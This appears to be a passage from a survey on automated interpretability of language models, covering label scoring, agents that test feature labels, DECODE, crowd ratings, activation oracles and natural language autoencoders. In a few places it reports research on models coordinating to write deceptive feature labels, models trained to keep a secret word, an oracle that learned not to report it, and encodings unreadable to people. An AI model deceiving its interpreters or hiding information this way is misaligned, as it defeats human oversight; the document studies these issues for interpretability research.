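The problem also affects two cheaper tests that EleutherAI tried in 2024. In detection, a language model reads a label and some texts, and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the model classifies them as fitting the label or not. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini cost about $125 with either test, compared with $4,700 for simulation.

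Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, stores the results of fuzzing tests. Chen looked at 500 features from GPT-2 small and found that 91 per cent of the activating texts had the most active token exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted, without using the label or the words, therefore gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the labels scored 0.838.

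The size of that gap is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it highlighted, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. When Chen instead assumed the highlights in the inactive texts were at random positions, the rule scored 0.880 and beat the language models in only about half of the runs.

Chen didn't show that the language models used the shortcut. A separate test on 49 features also didn't show that such shortcuts change which features appear best explained. The scores may therefore still rank features sensibly, even though we can learn little about the labels from how high the scores are.

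To make the level of a score meaningful, Chen recommends cutting the texts at random points and reporting each score next to the best one achievable without the label. On texts cut this way, the predictions of Jev, a commercial model for making decisions, had a correlation of 0.331 when it was given the real labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features, so they clearly depended on the labels. A half-right label could also pass this check, because it would still do much better than a random one.

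### How human and model labels have compared

In 2023, OpenAI paid contractors to write labels for comparison with GPT-4's. GPT-4's labels were worse than the contractors', and it was also a worse simulator than people were. Among the models, more capable ones wrote better labels.

By July 2024, EleutherAI considered labels written by language models similar to human ones. The average score for the human labels was imprecise because there were only 35 of them. The scoring may also have put the person who wrote them at a disadvantage, because a language model graded all the labels through detection and fuzzing, and EleutherAI notes that people don't necessarily write labels that do well on these tests. Measuring how helpful a label is to people might require a different kind of score.

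Atkinson and Feucht describe two other comparisons. In one, labels from GPT-3 scored higher than human labels for features of BERT, an older language model. GPT-3 had also written the texts used for scoring, so the scoring may have favoured its way of describing things. In the other, researchers built artificial neurons for images so that they knew the right description in advance. Human judges slightly preferred descriptions from MAIA, an agent based on GPT-4V, to those written by people.

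The models that wrote the explanations in these comparisons are now several generations old. The results show how quickly models caught up with people on short labels, but not whether people or models would do better today.

### Agents that test their own labels

A person who isn't sure whether a feature responds to every day of the week can type in "Saturday" and check. GPT-4 can't do this in the original procedure, because it writes its label from a fixed set of texts. OpenAI found in 2023 that labels scored higher if GPT-4 first suggested possible counterexamples and then revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. In later systems, a language model acts as an agent that proposes a label, then repeatedly writes texts to test it and revises it.

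*Multi-shot AutoInterp* applied such agents to SAE features that are hard to explain. The agents' labels gave 7.7 per cent higher prediction accuracy than labels from existing methods. One feature that had baffled the researchers turned out to respond to tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. Some features may therefore seem impossible to interpret only because nobody has experimented with them.

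*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests and revises feature labels. For each candidate label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs all 24 through the model being explained and ranks the candidates on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the difference between the two groups. It then looks at where a label did worst and proposes new versions.

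One feature's first label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Testing showed that this label missed the feature's main subject, informal French. All four revised labels mentioned French and ranked above the original. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" did about equally well, so the agent reported both and flagged the feature as having more than one meaning.

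The overall results are harder to interpret because each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. A revised label came first for 64 per cent of features when GPT-4o mini was the agent, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would still come first 80 per cent of the time. The Gemini and Claude figures are close to that, and the GPT-4o mini figure is well below it. These results show that revision often produces a better label, but not that a typical revised label is better than the original. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final version, on texts that the agent hadn't used.

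### When models both write and grade the labels

In most of these systems, language models write the labels and help grade them. Feldhus and Kopf object that this makes a high score ambiguous, because it may reflect a good label or a simulator that is good at guessing patterns regardless of the label.

The grading is only partly circular, because the real activations come from the model being explained, and neither the labeller nor the grader can change them. If the label is "Saturday" and the feature is never active on "Saturday", a fair sample of texts will reveal the mistake. But language models often decide which texts to include and what a vague label covers. Suppose the feature for working days has the label "scheduling terms". A grader trained on much the same text as the labeller might guess that the label covers "Monday" but not "calendar". The label would then score well but mislead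 a human reader.

Bills and colleagues worried about an extreme version of this, in which GPT-4's descriptions would work as a code that only GPT-4 could use. They checked and found that people also preferred the high-scoring descriptions. Kim, Lee and colleagues cite a more troubling 2025 experiment in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels for features.

There is also evidence that features can score well even when the model has learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In several settings, the average scores for these SAEs' features were similar to those for trained models. Such features may respond to real patterns in the text, such as a particular word, but they can't reveal anything the model learned.

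### DECODE: spreading a few human judgements over 16,384 features

DECODE is an interactive program in which an expert judges a small number of features and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested it on an SAE with 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

For each feature, the expert sees texts that activate it at strengths from weak to strong, and labels from three language models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity in meaning to the activating texts. DECODE treats agreement among the three labels, and among the scores, as a sign of reliability. The idea comes from qualitative research, where several people code the same interviews independently and compare their results.

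DECODE measures agreement among the labels by splitting them into phrases and grouping phrases with similar meanings. Suppose three models produce the labels "missing items", "things that are absent" and "missing data, legal documents". Each model has a total weight of 1, so the third model's two phrases have a weight of 0.5 each. A group counts in full if it has phrases from all three models, at half its weight if it has phrases from two, and not at all if it has phrases from only one. The group about absence therefore counts for 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the group about legal documents counts for 0. Dividing the total by the number of models gives an agreement score of 0.83.

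The expert works in three stages, starting by comparing pairs of similar features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label was accurate, and the expert could tell only by comparing the two features that the SAE had split one pattern arbitrarily. In the second stage, the expert judges whether a feature's labels fit its texts. If they don't, the expert works out why in the third stage. Each feature goes into one of five categories, shown here with the totals for the three experts who tried the program.

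| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels describe what the texts share | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no clear pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in the form of the words | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
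| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The categories suggest different remedies. Better prompts might fix a label that missed some syntax or context, but they can't help when a feature has no clear pattern, because the problem is then in the SAE.

The experts made only 138 to 168 judgements each, in about two hours. DECODE first shows them typical cases, to give the classifier something to learn from, then cases near the classifier's dividing line, and finally cases where two other classifiers disagree with it. When the classifier's predictions stop changing much, the expert lets it label the remaining features. The first expert personally assigned a final category to 88 features, about one in every 186.

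To measure the results' accuracy, Kim, Lee and colleagues compiled reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled these features separately, and the researcher then decided each answer with the help of Claude's reasons. The reference answers therefore reflect one person's reading of the categories, with some influence from Claude.

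The accuracy measure was the F1 score averaged over the five categories, which weights rare and common categories equally. Each expert's complete results scored between 0.37 and 0.41, only slightly better than the 0.36 from fixed cut-offs on the automatic scores with no human involvement. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the labels the classifier derived from them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The test was difficult for the classifier because DECODE had deliberately shown the experts many ambiguous features.

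Combining the three experts' results raised the score to 0.62. But the reference set contained only features that at least one expert had judged by hand, so the combined results no longer included any of the classifier's labels for those features. The 0.62 doesn't apply to the other 16,151 features, which make up nearly all of the SAE.

The experts were still better than the cut-offs at recognising noisy features. They identified 67 to 87 per cent of them, whereas the cut-offs identified 10 per cent and wrongly classed 58 per cent as well explained. However, the experts accepted only 55 to 75 per cent of the good labels, compared with 84 per cent for the cut-offs. In a safety audit, rejecting some good labels is probably less harmful than trusting labels for features with no clear meaning.

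All three experts also found that noise was by far the most common failure. This finding is more reliable than any single label, although the experts disagreed about how strictly to separate noisy features from well-explained ones.

### Is agreement evidence?

If three models each mislabel 20 per cent of features and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same feature only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they tend to mislabel the same features, that figure could be as high as 20 per cent. Agreement is therefore good evidence against an error peculiar to one model, but weak evidence against an error that all three are likely to make.

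DECODE's three models could easily make the same mistake, because they all described features using texts from Neuronpedia. If those texts mention Monday and Thursday but never Saturday, all three could write "days of the week" for a feature that responds only to working days, and the wrong label would get a perfect agreement score.

Kim, Lee and colleagues recognise that the models may share biases, so DECODE also uses automatic scores. But these scores compare activating texts with randomly chosen inactive ones, which would seldom mention Saturday. Llama also graded the labels, including its own, for detection and fuzzing. Disagreement between the models' labels may be more informative than agreement, since it means that at least one label is incomplete or wrong, and the expert can then look there.

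Agreement between models can also influence the people who check their labels. The second expert read the models' shared phrases before the texts. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the expert rejected the labels at first because few texts seemed to fit. On a closer look, the expert noticed expressions such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels, and reversed two other decisions in a similar way. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first idea one encounters. The new decisions may have been correct, but they weren't independent of the models' labels. The other two experts formed their own idea from the texts first and didn't show this pattern. Kim, Lee and colleagues now recommend reading the texts first.

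The third expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responded. DECODE doesn't offer this, though such a test would immediately settle the question about Saturday. Agents can already run these tests, so a person could use them to challenge the labels the models agree on.

### Making crowd ratings cheaper and more reliable

Experts are scarce, so researchers often pay members of the public to rate labels online. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found ways to make these ratings much more useful. Their raters looked at images rather than text because the neurons came from two vision models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16.

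Earlier studies usually showed raters the images that most activated a neuron and asked how well the label matched. A label such as "animal" can do well on this test even if the neuron responds only to lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues instead asked raters which images contained what the label named, and correlated their answers with the neuron's activity. Doing this for every image in the collection, with three raters, would have cost about $600 per label.

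Most of that money would go to rating uninformative images. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 has a 91 per cent chance of containing none. Importance sampling chooses informative images more often, in this case images that strongly activate the neuron and probably show a lizard. SigLIP, a cheap image model, estimates the probability that an image shows a lizard. An image that is 20 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample gets one-twentieth of the weight, so that the uneven sampling doesn't distort the result. Importance sampling gave the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

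The raters' mistakes were another problem. They were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which matters a great deal for rare things. Suppose that 1 per cent of images show a lizard and two raters both say that a particular image does. A majority vote would accept their answer, but Bayes' rule also takes into account how rare lizards are:

(0.87² × 0.01) ÷ (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

The chance that the image shows a lizard is only 31 per cent. If SigLIP's initial estimate had been 50 per cent, the same two answers would have raised it to 98 per cent.

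Combining ratings with Bayes' rule cut the number needed by a further factor of about five, but only when SigLIP supplied the starting probability for each image. When every image started at 1 per cent, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote. The reduction therefore came from mixing human ratings with a model's estimates. Other methods similarly use a few human labels to correct many labels from a language model.

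Together, the two techniques reduced the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720. Two raters looked at 90 images for each of 1,000 neuron-label pairs, at 72 cents per pair. The researchers expected the measured correlations to be off by about 12 per cent on average, or 16 per cent without SigLIP's starting probabilities.

The winning method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only 0.19. It chooses labels with the help of SigLIP, so using SigLIP to interpret the ratings could have favoured it. It still came first without SigLIP's starting probabilities, but by a smaller margin. Two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, perhaps because they described only the images that activated a neuron most.

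The same savings may not apply to language models. Reading a passage takes longer than glancing at a photograph, and members of the public may not recognise a pattern in legal or medical text. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that non-expert raters could favour simple labels over accurate ones that require specialist knowledge. In their tests, choosing examples by activation alone also saved many ratings, though fewer than with SigLIP. This method should be easy to try with text because it needs only the feature's activation values.

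## Training a model to describe activations from labelled examples

An agent that tests its own labels has to start over for each feature. Developers can instead train one language model to take an activation as input and describe it in words. Such a verbalizer can describe a new activation in the time it takes to write a sentence, and it isn't limited to features that an SAE has found.

The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each example has an activation from the target (the model being explained), a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the right answer. The verbalizer, the model being trained to answer, is often a copy of the target. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the activation goes in at those positions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) scale the activation to the same length as the placeholder's own internal state,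 then add the two. If the state is (3, 4), with length 5, and the activation is (0, 20), they shrink the activation to (0, 5) and get (3, 9). This lets them insert activations from different layers without adjusting anything by hand.

This training requires a correct label for each activation, and activations are not labelled to begin with. Developers have taken labels from people, from facts they planted in a prompt, and from interpretability tools.

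### Answers from people and answers planted in a prompt

MILAN, a 2022 system for vision models, learned from people's descriptions of the images that activated each neuron. Such descriptions take people a lot of time to write, and a system trained on them also learns the labellers' mistakes, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to lizards. People would have even less information for labelling a whole activation from a language model, because they could read the text that produced it but couldn't see which parts of that text it still reflects.

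In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) avoided this problem by deciding the answer in advance. Suppose the target is instructed to talk like a pirate, and a customer then asks about a refund. Researchers run the target on this text and save its activations. The right answer to "How will the assistant speak?" is "like a pirate", because that was the instruction. OpenAI's model o1-preview wrote the dataset's 16,732 examples, which would have taken a person about 280 hours at a minute each.

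A verbalizer could learn to copy out the instruction if it always received the activations at the instruction's tokens. Pan and colleagues therefore hide those activations in some examples and supply only activations from later in the conversation, which reflect the instruction only to the extent that the target model has carried it forward.

The weakness of planted facts is that the label describes the prompt, and nobody checks that the fact is still present in the activation. The *LatentQA* abstract calls its dataset "pseudo-labeled". If the target's activation no longer contains the pirate instruction at the chosen layer, "like a pirate" is still the right answer in training, so the verbalizer learns to state things it can't get from the activation.

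Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think this happens often. They found that LatentQA's questions are about specific details of complicated prompts, and that these details are often hard to retrieve from activations. They suspect that this teaches verbalizers to guess or to give vague answers. They also object that the questions are about the contents of the user's prompt rather than the target's reasoning. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the further limitation that what a verbalizer learns from these examples may not carry over to other activations.

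Karvonen and colleagues trained more general verbalizers, which they call activation oracles, on about a million examples. They combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, from seven existing classification datasets. They also added a task that needs no labeller. The oracle gets the activations of up to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The answers come from the text, so the number of examples is practically unlimited.

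Karvonen and colleagues tested this third task, prediction, by comparing two mixtures of 400,000 examples, one without it and one in which it made up 60 per cent of the examples. The mixture with the prediction task did better on most measures, although it contained far fewer questions with written answers. Training took little compute. An 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 hours on a newer one.

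The researchers then tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. It seldom expressed doubt, even though most of its answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues explain that it was not trained to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

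They had trained their oracles only on activations from the original model, before anyone taught it to keep a secret. Training an oracle on the secret-keeping model itself might seem better, but Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words. For the copies that gave helpful hints and had no ordinary chat in their fine-tuning data, the results were:

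| Activations used to train the oracle | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracle failed to name the word, but a simple classifier could still detect it inside the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle had learned not to report it. The oracle probably learned to treat the word as background because it was present in every training activation but was never the answer to a training question. Such a dataset can train the verbalizer to leave something out even when every label is correct.

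Bauer and colleagues tried to improve the questions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a piece of the target's written reasoning and told it to cut the text in two, then ask something about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the average score on their new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. With further changes, such as using activations from five layers, the score reached 0.435. The labels are still synthetic and depend on Sonnet's guess about what the activations contain. The experiment doesn't show how well answers written by people would have worked, because it compares one synthetic dataset with another.

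### Answers from interpretability tools

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took the correct answers from experiments on the target model and analyses of it. They trained separate verbalizers on three kinds of question.

The first asks what kind of text activates a feature. The answer is the feature's label on Neuronpedia, which a language model wrote.

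In another task, the verbalizer has to predict how the target's answer would change if part of its internal state were replaced. For example, the target might get "Paris is the capital of" and a list of countries to choose from. The researchers replace its activation at one token with the activation from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, and to what.

The remaining question is how the input affects the target's answer. The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the verbalizer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the answer would change for only 8.6 per cent of the questions, although removing the hint changed it for 67 per cent.

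The hint task had 12,642 training examples, and the task of replacing activations had about 13,500 when Llama 3.1 8B was the target. The number of feature labels is less clear, because the paper's abstract mentions tens of thousands of explanations, the main text describes 131,000 features in every layer, and the appendix gives 131,000 in total.

For each kind of question, the researchers compared a model trained to explain itself with a different model trained to explain it.

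| Question | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? | Llama | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What if this activation changed? | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What if this activation changed? | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| What if the hint were removed? | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| What if the hint were removed? | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

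The feature scores are an LLM judge's ratings, out of 100, of how closely each description matches the Neuronpedia label. The other scores are the percentage of predictions that were exactly right. When one person compared 100 pairs of feature descriptions, the judge agreed with that person in 64 cases, including shared ties, and preferred the opposite description in 3.

Training on feature labels passes on the labels' errors. Li, Guo and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. They attributed 43.5 per cent of the zero scores to the Neuronpedia label and only about 27 per cent to a clear mistake by the verbalizer. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". Its label describes technical and algorithmic terms, while the verbalizer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

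A verbalizer can do better than its training data because random errors in the labels tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. When the researchers scored descriptions by simulation, Llama's got 45.1 and the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on got 43.3. But the verbalizer will learn a consistent error, such as labelling every working-days feature "days of the week". The simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so its scores might not reveal such an error.

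The answers to the other two kinds of question record what the target did, so they contain no such errors of description. Collecting them requires only extra runs of the target and no labeller. However, each answer is true only of the particular change the researchers made. Li, Guo and colleagues replaced activations in blocks of eight or nine layers at once, so their verbalizers learned nothing about the effect of changing a single layer.

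Self-explanation also needed fewer labels. With 1,024 features per layer, or about 32,000 in all, Llama reached 71 and 80 per cent of its final scores on the two measures for new features, while Qwen reached 35 and 24 per cent of its own. Writing 32,000 labels by hand at a minute each would take about 530 hours, which is a large job but possible for a team.

### The argument that a model has privileged access to itself

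Li, Guo and colleagues argue that the scores show privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internal states to explain itself in a way that other models can't. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. A model's activations contain information about how it is processing an input that isn't available from the text.
2. The model's later layers already turn these activations into words, so its weights are suited to them. Another model's weights aren't.
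3. A copy of the model keeps this advantage when developers fine-tune it to write explanations.
4. With the same training, the copy should therefore explain the model better than another model can, even a more capable one.
5. It does, for all three kinds of question.

The conclusion is that the copy's explanations draw on the model's internal states.

The evidence for step 5 is good, but closely related models can describe a model's features as well as the model itself can, or better. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of Llama 3.1 8B, described the later model's features just as well as that model did (77.0 against 76.2). When Gemma 2 9B was the target, its chat version scored 57.1, while Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43.5. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, as Li, Guo and colleagues point out.

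Their results for Llama 3.1 70B support this. This model is much larger than the target and has longer activations, so the researchers needed an extra layer to convert one kind into the other. On whole activations, the larger model's descriptions scored 12.6 when that layer started with random values and 33.8 when the researchers first trained it to match the two models' activations. The target scored 49.7 when explaining itself. Much of the larger model's disadvantage therefore came from converting the activations. This is consistent with step 2, but it suggests that privileged access is more a matter of compatibility than of self-knowledge.

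The inference from step 5 to the conclusion has a bigger problem. A copy has the same knowledge and habits as the target, so it can often predict what the target will do by working out what it would do itself. The hint task doesn't involve inserting an activation, and a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question.

Li, Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters for the questions about changed activations. They retrained the verbalizers without the inserted activation, the only direct clue to what they had swapped in. Qwen's score for explaining itself fell from 64.0 to 59.9, still well above the 54.1 that Llama achieved with the activation. Without the activation, Qwen kept 5.8 points of its 9.9-point lead over Llama. With Llama as the target, 3.5 of the 6.9 points remained. The activation helped by about 4 points in one case and 3 in the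 other, but at least half of the advantage came from something else.

### Could the text alone have given the answer?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to verbalizers in general. If a verbalizer gets activations from a text about the United States and correctly answers "dollar" when asked about the currency, it may have found "dollar" in the activations. But it may have found only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge, in which case its answer reveals nothing about the target that we couldn't learn from the text.

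As a control, the researchers gave the same language model the text and the question without any activations. They used six types of fact from earlier tests of verbalizers, including currencies, the national origin of foods and the sports that athletes play. They also tested Patchscopes, an earlier method that inserts an activation into a model without training it to explain anything, and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA. Accuracies are averaged over the six types.

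| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

This shows that a high score on these questions is no evidence that the verbalizers used the activations for anything except recovering the text. The result doesn't prove that they ignored the activations.

A further experiment showed that the text can be recovered. The researchers trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had Llama answer the questions from the reconstructions. Llama again averaged 0.64.

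Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether verbalizers can report something that only the target has learned. They invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, fine-tuned a target on their biographies, and questioned a verbalizer that had never seen the biographies. In the easiest version, the attributes fitted the names, and the LatentQA verbalizer got 72 per cent of the countries right. It got 3 per cent right when the researchers shuffled the attributes so that the names no longer gave any clue, and none when the attributes were also made up, so it had evidently been guessing countries from names in the easiest version.

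They then did the reverse and trained the verbalizer on facts about a set of invented people. Its average accuracy was 0.24 when the target had been trained on the same facts and 0.27 when it had not. If the verbalizer's answers had reflected only information in the target, its accuracy should have been much lower in the second case, so the answers apparently came from the verbalizer's own training.

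Another possible explanation for these low scores is that the activations may barely contain the facts. A simple classifier trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, and guessing would score at least 0.1 because each attribute had at most ten possible answers. However, this doesn't explain why the verbalizer gave answers the target had never learned. The experiments also used only models with about 8 billion parameters.

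### Replies and better tests

After seeing an earlier version of this criticism, Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on their own set of invented people with shuffled attributes. The target's input was just "My name is" and a name, so it contained none of the attributes. On the open models, the oracles answered about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained model. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle answered 35 per cent correctly.

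This is evidence that a verbalizer can recover something the target has learned that isn't in the text, but the verbalizer is far from reliable. Some of the errors may come from the targets, which answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

AObench, which Bauer and colleagues released in June 2026, includes a more direct check that uses activations from exactly the same tokens in two different contexts. For example, the words "so the answer must be" could follow a problem about trains or one about ice cubes. A verbalizer should give different descriptions if it uses what the target has carried forward from each context, and not only the tokens. Bauer and colleagues report that their improved oracles did significantly better on this test.

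They also found a task on which an oracle reading activations did better than a model reading the text. The task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and answers were marked out of five. The original oracle scored 1.26 when given only the last token's activation and 2.10 when given the activations of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen's own when it answered the same question from the full text. Tests that supply a single activation may therefore underestimate verbalizers.

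But in a broader control, Bauer and colleagues trained a model in the same way as an oracle, except that it received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this control only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, they argue, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, but they would be no better than a careful reader of the text at monitoring what a model is doing.

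*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a verbalizer that writes out the content of an activation without receiving a question. An ordinary verbalizer asked "What is this person's favourite food?" can guess "pizza" from the question alone. Removing the question prevents this kind of guess, but the verbalizer can still fill gaps from its general knowledge.

Repeating the question is a safeguard that takes less work. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases passed. Like agreement between labelling models, this can't catch a mistake that comes up every time, and it can't recover a word that the verbalizer has learned never to output.

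Bauer and colleagues had less success when they trained their oracles on preference data, and they couldn't get an LLM judge to reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. They advise researchers to read the training data and the oracle's answers themselves. For the early stages of training, they are more hopeful about natural language autoencoders, which learn by rebuilding an activation from its description and so don't need to be given the right answer.

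## Checking a description by rebuilding the activation from it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two models. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. In its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Researchers have since disputed how much an accurate reconstruction shows about whether the explanation is true.

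### The round trip and its score

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the description, and a learned conversion turns its internal state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

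The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train both parts to reduce the squared error. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The double bars mean that one subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. To make the result easier to interpret, researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. This gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

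FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the descriptions were no more useful than the average. Take two activations of only two numbers each, whose average is (0.8, 0):

| Original | Rebuilt | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.128 | 0.36 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.080 | 0.36 |

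The loss is the average of 0.128 and 0.080, or 0.104, and the FVE is 1 − 0.104 ÷ 0.36 = 0.71. The NLAs for the three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Starting from Claude's summaries

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, so the reconstructor was decoding text that no person could understand. These runs had started from plain copies of the target, which had never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word.

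The researchers therefore added a first stage of supervised fine-tuning. They cut off passages at random points, and Claude Opus 4.5 summarized the four or five things a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This stage usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

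Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description.
3. Training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's starting point.
4. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the original activation as the right answer.

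If three descriptions have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the average is 0.3, so training makes the first two more likely and the third less likely. Each time the number of training steps doubles, the FVE rises by roughly the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

No person writes or rates the descriptions, but the method still depends on synthetic data. Claude's summaries used short paragraphs under bold topic headings, and the finished NLAs' descriptions still follow that format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" by asking Claude to imagine what another model is thinking, and that this introduces unknown biases.

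In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much of the summaries' content survives reinforcement learning. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude instead wrote a love of Carthage into each summary, only 0.6 per cent of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 200 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, and praise of Carthage takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

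False statements were much harder to remove. Zhang and Turner asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely untrue, and trained a second NLA on them. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts.

| Summaries used at the start | Final FVE | True claims after fine-tuning | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
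| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Claude had usually quoted the last word of each text correctly even when told to make everything up, which may explain part of the result. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, the one about the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the remaining text may add little to the score, whether it is true or false. Zhang and Turner used one fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the percentages may not apply to larger NLAs.

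### Editing a description to change the model

If a description reflects something the model uses, we should be able to change the model's behaviour by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme.

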